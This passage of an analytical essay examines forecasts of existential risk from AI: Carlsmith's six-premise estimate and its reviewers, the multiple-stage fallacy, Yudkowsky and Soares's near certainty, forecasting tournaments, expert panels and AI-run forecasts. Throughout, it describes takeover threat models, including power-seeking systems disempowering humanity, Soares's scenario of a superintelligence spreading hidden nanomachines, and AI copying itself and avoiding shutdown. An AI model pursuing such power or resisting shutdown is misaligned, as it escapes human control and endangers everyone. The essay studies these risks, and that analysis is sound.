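|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| AI warning | 20% | 50% | 1% | 10.5% |
| AI warning, more doubt | 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.9% |
| AI warning, higher starting point | 20% | 50% | 30% | 25% |

A precaution can therefore be worthwhile even if the argument for it is probably wrong. If the precaution is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 4%, the researcher needs only about a 16% chance that the argument is sound.

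The formula applies to a figure that assumes the argument is sound. Hubinger's "more than 10%" seems to be a credence, which already allows for the chance that the argument is wrong, so a listener should not discount it again.

The 1% could come from history, since no technology has yet killed everyone, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to reference classes applies here too. It could also come from other dangers, since a researcher who gives up the argument that AI will escape human control may still think terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen. Or the researcher could ask people who reject the argument to estimate the risk, though LeCun would say less than 0.01% and others would say much more.

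None of these settles the figure, because "the argument is flawed" could describe many different futures. It covers every way the argument could fail, including by understating the danger, as the Bravo designers' model did. Someone who has reasoned about AI in one way for years may also find it hard to say what they would believe without that reasoning.

The risk assumed if the argument is flawed often matters less for a warning than for a reassurance. In the AI example, changing this figure from 1% to 0.01% lowers the result only from 10.5% to about 10%, whereas in the collider example nearly the whole result depends on the equivalent figure. It matters more to someone who thinks the argument is probably flawed, or who suspects that the risk would be high even if the argument fails. Doubt about the argument most reduces forecasts of near certainty, like that of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate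 Soares. It could raise or lower an estimate built from several steps, like Joe Carlsmith's 5%.

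## Joe Carlsmith's 5% and the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares

Unlike Hubinger and Hinton, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, showed how he reached his number. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a chance of about 5% that AI systems outside human control will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity, which includes outcomes that people survive. The estimate excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI they control.

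### Six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Power is useful for almost any goal (philosophers call this instrumental convergence), so an APS system with faulty goals might seek power that nobody meant it to have. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

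| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some APS systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
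| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least sure of premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, he thought that training systems firmly against any visible power-seeking might help a lot. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas. Damage on that scale is far short of losing control of the world, and it might frighten people into acting.

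Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and his most pessimistic inputs gave about 40%. He also had doubts about the argument as a whole, because detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong and because most of the people he discussed AI with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He tried to adjust for both but did not say by how much.

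Multiplying probabilities magnifies small disagreements. If one reader lowers every premise's probability by a fifth, the result falls to about 1.3%. If another raises each by a fifth, with a cap of 100%, it rises to about 13%. Their conclusions differ tenfold, even though their estimates for premise 1 are 52% and 78%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* found no published account of which premises had changed. Even certainty about premises 1 and 2 would bring the total only to 9.9%, so Carlsmith must have become more pessimistic about a later premise or about scenarios that the six premises leave out. In a reply to one reviewer, he wrote that he was thinking of revising premise 5, since a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to lose control altogether than he had assumed. Doubling premise 5 to 80% would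 double the total.

### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published their answers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and later added more, bringing the total to twelve. The lowest overall estimate, 0.00002% (one in five million), came from the philosopher David Thorstad. The highest, at least 77%, came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares based that figure on a shorter version of the argument, but he also gave quick estimates for the six premises.

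| Premise | Thorstad | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 75% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 0.1% | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 65% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 0.5% | 40% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 0.00002% | 5% | 69% |

Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems were coming. Thorstad and Soares disagree mainly about premises 3 and 5, which account for a factor of about 170,000 in the three-million-fold gap between their estimates. Thorstad accepts that more power would help nearly anything with goals, even a toddler or a toad, but he denies that an AI would therefore try to disempower humanity. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading mathematical arguments for power-seeking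 face five challenges. Objections like these are good reasons for a low estimate, but hardly for one as low as his one in five million. If there is even a one in a thousand chance that his reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is 5%, the total risk is at least 250 times his estimate.

The other ten ranged from below 0.001% to 65%. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave APS systems only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070, an estimate that AI progress since then has made hard to defend. Leopold Aschenbrenner, at 0.5%, expected that people could correct most failures, and that uncorrected systems might have values not much worse than ours.

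The twelve estimates have a mean of about 17% and a median of about 3%. Averaging their log-odds gives about 1.3%, or about 7% without the two lowest estimates. One of the two reviewers who gave those lowest estimates may have misread a premise.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thought Carlsmith's method produced much of his low estimate. He was applying a criticism Yudkowsky had made years earlier. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president and gave him a 2% chance, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky criticized this way of estimating in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*.

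Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one takes full account of the stages before it. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's suspicion that Silver pictured the later stages with his original beliefs about Trump, rather than the beliefs he would have held after watching Trump win the earlier ones. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who passes each of six stages with 80% probability, and a 50% chance that he is a weak one, who passes each with 20%. Before the race, each stage has a 50% probability, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so the correct probabilities are 50%, 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%, which multiply to 13%.

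People also avoid probabilities near 100% because they sound overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that someone who always avoids them can drive the probability of anything towards zero by adding stages. Soares calculates in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that giving each step a 50% probability yields about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and he observes that Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Soares's own estimates were 77% with three steps and 69% with six, which illustrates the problem.

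Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to happen. If someone predicts that lightning will strike you while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, it makes sense to multiply the probabilities. It takes skill to choose steps that match the real uncertainties. He thought the argument about AI needs at least two or three: someone builds the systems, controlling them is hard, and people fail to control them. He also doubted that these are strongly linked, because the difficulty of controlling AI has little to do with when it arrives.

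He had tried a three-step version, and it also came to about 5%. This is weak evidence against the charge, because he had tried to make the two versions agree. A survey by Bates is a slightly better test. Bates asked 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in AI risk, for the probability of each step and for the overall probability of catastrophe if advanced AI is invented. The average answers for the steps multiply to 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Multiplying the steps therefore lowered the estimate by about a quarter at most, though respondents may have adjusted one answer to fit the other, which would hide some of the effect.

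Soares's better point is that the method lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome gets the list of requirements. He offered a list for survival, with numbers he did not hold himself: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%). If humanity needs all three, its chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three, so the result depends mostly on whether they are necessary. The same question applies to Carlsmith's own premises, and he admitted that an AI could seize power even if some of them are false.

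*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing alternatives instead of requirements can cause the opposite error. Ten independent routes to disaster at 5% each give a total of 40%. If the true figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%. A forecaster can try both methods and investigate any large gap between the results.

### When most plausible values are low

Bates used the survey to argue that most people overestimate the risk. Bates's best estimate is 1.6%, far below the 18.7% that comes from multiplying the average answers. Bates, whose background is in health economics, borrowed a method for problems whose inputs are uncertain by factors of ten or more. It uses the whole range of plausible numbers for each step instead of a single number. A catastrophe requires every step, so one very low value makes the whole product low.

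Suppose catastrophe requires three steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 90% or 2%, independently of the others. There is a seven-in-eight chance that at least one step has a probability of 2%, which would put the risk of catastrophe below 2%. Otherwise, the risk is 73%. The average is 9.7%, which isn't close to the risk in any of the possible cases. Bates concludes from the survey that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

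The arithmetic is correct, but a decision that cannot wait depends on the average, here 9.7%, not the most likely value. When the inputs are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so admitting more uncertainty about each input doesn't lower the average. A researcher who replaces 18.7% with 1.6% because low values are more common ignores the high-risk cases, which matter most.

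The independence assumption also affects the result. If there is an even chance that the three steps in the example are all 90% likely or all 2% likely, the risk is either 73% or almost zero, and the average is 36%. Soares gives a higher probability than Thorstad for every premise, which suggests some link of this kind.

Bates accepts that a 1.6% chance of losing control to AI would still be serious, and compares it to donating bone marrow with a 1.6% chance of dying. The essay's most useful recommendation is that funders investigate whether controlling AI will turn out to be easy, rather than refine an average. The precaution in the earlier example costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50 half the time. Taking it without knowing which case is real gains 1.4 units on average. Someone who could find out first would take it only in the 73% case and would gain 2.2 on average, so the information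 is worth up to 0.7 units. The recommendation therefore makes sense if funders can find out before they have to decide.

### Expecting to be more worried later

Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled in about a year. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) advises people to worry now about as much as they expect to when they can see very advanced AI up close.

The reasoning is that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone's credence is 2%, but they think there is a 30% chance that it will be 20% in ten years and a 70% chance that it will be 1%. The average is 6.7%, so their credence should already be 6.7%. If they wait for evidence that they more or less expect, they lose years in which they could have prepared.

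The chance of a large rise in credence has a limit. If a person at probability *p* has a chance *q* of later reaching *k* times *p*, their average future credence is at least q × k × p. That average must equal *p*, so *q* can't be more than 1/k. As Carlsmith puts it, you should never think it more than 50% likely that your credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. So someone at 1% must be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. Many people who dismiss the risk would probably hesitate to say that.

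Expecting a small rise can be reasonable. A person with a credence of 10% may think there is an 80% chance of rising to 12% and a 20% chance of dropping to 2%, because these average to 10%. The rule also assumes that the later credence will be a sound response to evidence. Someone who expects to be swayed by frightened colleagues has no reason to raise their credence in advance.

The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Someone who thinks disaster is 95% likely gives survival a 5% chance, so they should think it at most 10% likely that future evidence will ever bring them to even odds.

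### Near certainty without hedging

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. This is not a prediction that anyone will build it, and they want governments to prevent that.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them, and do not understand how the systems work inside. A superintelligence would therefore end up with goals that nobody chose, and most such goals would give it no reason to keep people alive. In his review, Soares described how it might kill them by designing microscopic machines, hiring people over the internet to make the first parts, and letting the machines spread unnoticed until they had reached everyone.

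Soares doubts that a smaller disaster would come first and serve as a warning, because few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. He also doubts that people would heed such a warning. He wrote that Covid-19 cost the world about ten trillion dollars, and governments still had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

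In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares defend their confidence by saying that some outcomes are easier to predict than the path to them. Their example is an ice cube in a glass of hot water, which will melt even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. They think almost every path from superintelligence leads to extinction and that many things must go right for humanity to survive, while Carlsmith thinks a catastrophe would require many things to go wrong. This disagreement explains more of the gap between their estimates than any single premise does.

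The ice cube is a good example of an easy prediction because physicists understand heat and have watched ice melt many times. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so the confidence has to come from the argument alone. Someone might put the risk at 20% if the argument fails. By the formula from the collider debate, they must then be about 94% sure the argument is sound to reach an overall risk of 95%.

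Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to be completely certain. When Hinton described Yudkowsky as 99.999% confident, they responded in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, that this would be "an insane degree of confidence". The same page quotes about a dozen researchers who worry about AI. Among those who give a number, the highest is Dan Hendrycks's "> 80%", so near certainty is unusual even among the experts Yudkowsky and Soares cite in support.

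Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a flat warning to a p(doom) for several reasons. A single number does not distinguish people who think the world cannot prevent disaster from people who think it can but won't. If the public hears only that disaster cannot be prevented, it may give up, which could help make the forecast true. They also complain that people in Silicon Valley trade these numbers like baseball cards and forget what they refer to. In their view, a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the field.

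If that is right, Carlsmith's original estimate supports the policy Yudkowsky and Soares want, and the case for it does not depend on near certainty. A reader who thinks the risk is 5% might reject the book as overconfident without noticing that Yudkowsky and Soares would consider 5% enough to justify a shutdown. But they could not honestly give 5% as their own estimate when they believe the risk is much higher. They could say plainly that they are nearly sure and that people who are much less sure should still want to stop. Whether a 5% risk is in fact high enough to justify a shutdown is a separate question.

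The website also answers people who find the disagreement among experts reassuring. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this disagreement a sign of an immature field. They write that practically every Manhattan Project scientist would have agreed that a global nuclear war could be a catastrophe, whereas Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun about a technology all three helped create. Immaturity usually makes a field harmless. Physicists who still argued about the nature of matter, for example, could not have built a bomb. AI is an exception, since companies can make systems more powerful without understanding them. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs while still disagreeing about how they worked.

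This is a strong argument against complacency and a good reason to regulate AI developers, but it gives poor support for near certainty. If the field resembles alchemy, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, its pessimists may be as badly mistaken as its optimists. They accept that disagreement does not prove their thesis and tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves. Most readers can't do that with much confidence, so they also have to decide how much to trust the people making the arguments.

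### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote in an essay that humanity could hope only to "die with dignity". The essay shook many people in the AI safety community, although it contained little new argument. Ben Garfinkel, who had also reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought they were trusting Yudkowsky too much. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he collected some of Yudkowsky's past forecasts.

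Two of Yudkowsky's early predictions were plainly wrong. In 1999, when he was about 20, he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel's other examples are less clear. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who find a key insight and, with little computing power, write an AI that improves itself and soon transforms the world. Progress since then has depended on vast amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side suggested. Garfinkel also thinks that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had too many gaps to support the 50% chance of doom that he remembers giving at the time.

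Garfinkel said that he had picked unfavourable examples and that a full survey would look better. The list is therefore useless as a measure of accuracy, as Huang's and Hinton's chosen examples were. It can still show that Yudkowsky has been very confident and wrong about a similar question. In his 1999 forecast, as in his present one, he expected a new technology to kill everyone soon. Critics called it unfair to hold a young man's opinions against him. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky had founded an organisation and spent years of his life on the belief, so it was not like a careless school essay.

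The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people who break new ground will always have mixed records, and that others have cleaner records partly because they made no bold claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but recommended correcting for that and then giving his views substantial weight. In one of his examples, a person thinks Yudkowsky's main claims are 10% likely to be right, while Yudkowsky says 90%. The person halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% to correct for overconfidence, gives it a weight of 30% against their own estimate, and ends up at about 20%.

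Garfinkel answered that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of how likely it is to be true, and may have been early because they were overconfident. This seems right for anyone deciding whose probability estimate to adopt. Ngo's advice is better for someone deciding which arguments to study, and Garfinkel also recommends reading Yudkowsky's. Garfinkel later admitted that he had not properly supported his main conclusion, that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other people who have long studied the subject.

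Ngo also thought that a factor of two rarely changes a decision. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that near certainty changes priorities by far more than that. Preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% sure to kill everyone, but in half of futures if the risk is 50%. So a person who already supports precautions against AI still needs to know which figure is right before neglecting other dangers.

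The record is evidence against Yudkowsky's degree of confidence, but only weak evidence on whether AI is dangerous. Garfinkel himself put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single-digit percentages, and called that "extremely high". Part of the 2008 forecast looks better now than it did when Garfinkel wrote, because AI systems now help to build their successors, as Hubinger warned, though in enormous data centres rather than a basement.

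## Scoring forecasts of AI progress and catastrophe

Garfinkel chose Yudkowsky's forecasts with hindsight, whereas the organisers of a forecasting tournament choose the questions in advance and score everyone's answers. The largest such tournament on threats to humanity is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it against extinction forecasts.

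### The 2022 tournament

The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute counted 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in an overview, but in September 2025 it reported 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The later figures are probably right, because a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* refers to forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

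Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, moved into mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another team. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers paid for accuracy and for written reasons that helped others forecast better.

| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
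| At least 10% of humanity dies in a catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, as the institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

The debate was poor, so this doesn't prove that the arguments are unpersuasive. Participants who commented on the announcement described typing to a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for a reply. One participant had forgotten the question by the time the reply came. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Philosophers who think peers should move their views towards each other's usually have in mind two people who have shared their reasons fully,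 and many of these participants had not.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as one of the most serious dangers, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The question's wording may matter too. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among people used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a small fraction of the effect found in the survey could exceed the difference between 3% and 0.38%.

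### Paying for forecasts that nobody will be alive to score

A forecaster who is paid only after the outcome is known has no incentive to forecast extinction carefully. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that the usual tournament format is poorly suited to questions about existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

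The tournament partly solved this problem with reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what other participants would say. The organisers could score the second answer straight away. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% but expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.4% can report both figures honestly, since she earns money for the 0.4% and loses none for the 5%.

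The hope is that people who understand others' reasoning well also judge the world well. A more ambitious version pays two teams that can't communicate for matching each other's forecasts. If each team expects the other to study the evidence carefully, its best strategy is to do the same. But the teams could also match by both giving a conventional figure like 1%, and they would be paid even if that figure were wrong.

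Participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists this among the reasons to trust the superforecasters' figures, but it is a weak reason because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone with typical opinions will therefore predict the group's answers well whether or not the group is right.

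### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
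|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On each line, the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four outcomes are closer to one test than to four independent ones, since a person who expected slow progress in AI would have missed them all. A fairer estimate is therefore that the results favour the experts by perhaps 4 to 1, a modest advantage, rather than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four ratios together.

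The experts' advantage disappears over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. One reason is that both superforecasters and experts expected climate technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts overestimated it more. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So the experts' better results on AI may come partly from a habit of expecting fast change, which happened to be right for AI.

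Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the second rule. The success of "nothing will change" is no reassurance about extinction, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and someone who predicted every year that humanity would survive would be right in every year before an extinction.

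The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy was correlated with their views about the long-range risks, and found correlations close to zero in every case. The tournament results therefore don't support preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% because they have better records, or the experts' 3% because they did better on the mathematics benchmarks. However, 38 questions, many of them related, measure a person's skill only roughly, so the institute could have missed a real link. The next large batch of answers comes in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

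Not all excellent forecasters agree with the superforecasters. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a very strong record, gives a higher risk from AI than the average superforecaster. But Samotsvety is only one team, and the commenter admitted to having higher estimates too.

### Speed and danger

AI has continued to progress faster than most forecasts since then. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with predictions by superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Only company leaders mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached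 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

People can underestimate AI progress without underestimating the danger of AI. The chance of extinction by AI is the chance that powerful enough AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Suppose a superforecaster who put the chance of extinction at 0.38% thought there was a 75% chance that such AI would arrive by 2100. Their estimate of the chance of extinction, given its arrival, would be about 0.5%. If they now become certain that it will arrive, their overall estimate rises from 0.38% to 0.5%, still far from 3%. To reach 3%, they would have to change their mind about what powerful AI would do, and a score on FrontierMath is weak evidence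 about that.

The speed of AI progress and the risk of catastrophe are linked, since faster progress leaves less time to find safeguards. A forecaster who badly underestimated the speed should therefore raise their estimate of the risk somewhat, and by more if they were counting on having that time.

### What the two sides disagree about

In a 2024 study, the institute brought together a smaller group who disagreed sharply and gave them longer to argue. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how people worried about AI worked with sceptics to find what divided them. The worried side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other.

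They were looking for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. An example with invented numbers shows how a crux works:

| | Chance the testers find this | Risk by 2100 if they do | Risk by 2100 if they don't | Risk by 2100 now |
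|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 40% | 23% | 18% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.5% | 0.08% | 0.12% |

The gap between them is now about 19.9 points. It widens to 22.5 if the testers find the ability and narrows to 17.9 if they don't. If the chance of a positive finding is 25%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 19.1 points, less than one point narrower than it is now. The real result was similar, with one of the best cruxes expected to close about 1 point of a gap of roughly 20.

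This makes it less likely that events will soon settle the argument. It also fits the 2022 tournament, where the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern among specialists, who often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks even when they have similar training, work in the same organisations and use the same data.

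The sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried side gave 40%. Severe negative effects include more than extinction, so these figures can't be compared directly with those for 2100. Still, they suggest that many of the sceptics doubt the timing of a disaster this century more than they doubt that AI is dangerous. This distinction is rarely clear in public arguments between "doomers" and "sceptics", and a researcher who warns of disaster within ten years has to defend that timeline separately from the claim that AI is dangerous.

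### The expert panel

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public roughly every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, reports that experts and superforecasters both expected AI to matter more to society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and that superforecasters had raised their estimates about twice as much as experts. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

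AI progress is still outpacing forecasts. The survey asked the panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Both groups' median forecasts were about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at just over three hours.

The next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ran in May and June 2026 and asked about harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public said 35%. Superforecasters thought such an event slightly more likely than experts did, so they are not simply complacent about AI.

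The experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 depended heavily on how fast AI progresses. They put the chance at 1% if AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

The panel's overall figure was 2% by 2050. Hubinger's is at least five times higher, for a worse outcome in less than half the time. He may know things that the panel doesn't, and the panel has so far underestimated the pace of AI progress. But a listener who hears that "experts" fear extinction should know that a large panel of experts gives a much lower number than Hubinger does.

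LEAP's first report misreported a survey result as a probability. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will say so, and that most of the rest will disagree, is not giving rapid progress a 23% chance. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

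### Forecasts by AI systems

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems do the forecasting. As *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains, four leading models each estimate the probability of various harms, and AIRO reports their median. The models search the web, read what they find and give a short rationale, and they repeat this every week. At the launch they were more worried than the human panel:

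| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Human experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI systems | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

From 2050 on, the AI systems' ordinary estimate is higher than the experts' estimate for a world of rapid progress. The main reason to take the AI systems' estimates seriously is that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on a standard set of forecasting questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but says that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of questions. Questions about extinction are very different from ordinary ones, so the AI systems may be less accurate on them.

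The four models are also less independent than four people would be. Two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all were trained on much the same text, including years of human argument about p(doom). Even so, their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

AIRO's most useful feature is that it also covers smaller harms, down to the loss of a thousand lives. Harford notes that we can observe these events and might learn something from them about the larger risks. If AI systems predict the smaller harms well for several years, they will have a track record of forecasting AI harm, which nobody has now.

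Forecasts of small disasters will not provide a record on catastrophe. Killing 10% of humanity would mean about 800,000 times as many deaths as a disaster that kills a thousand people. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event half as likely, about one in 60 disasters that kill at least a thousand people will reach that toll. If each tenfold increase makes it a fifth as likely, about one in 13,000 will. Forecasters could not easily tell from a few years of small disasters which rate holds for the largest ones. A superintelligent system that escaped control might not fit this pattern at all, because it could cause a catastrophe without causing smaller disasters first, as Soares expects.

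### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried scoring its own forecasts in public. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The story has two endings, and AI kills everyone in one of them.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the writers chose what they thought most likely for the main points, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. They gave the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The dates were close to most of the writers' modes (the single most likely year) but earlier than their medians (the year by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened). The "2027" in the title made this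 difference easy to miss. A forecaster who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to each of the next two years and less to each later year has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2029.

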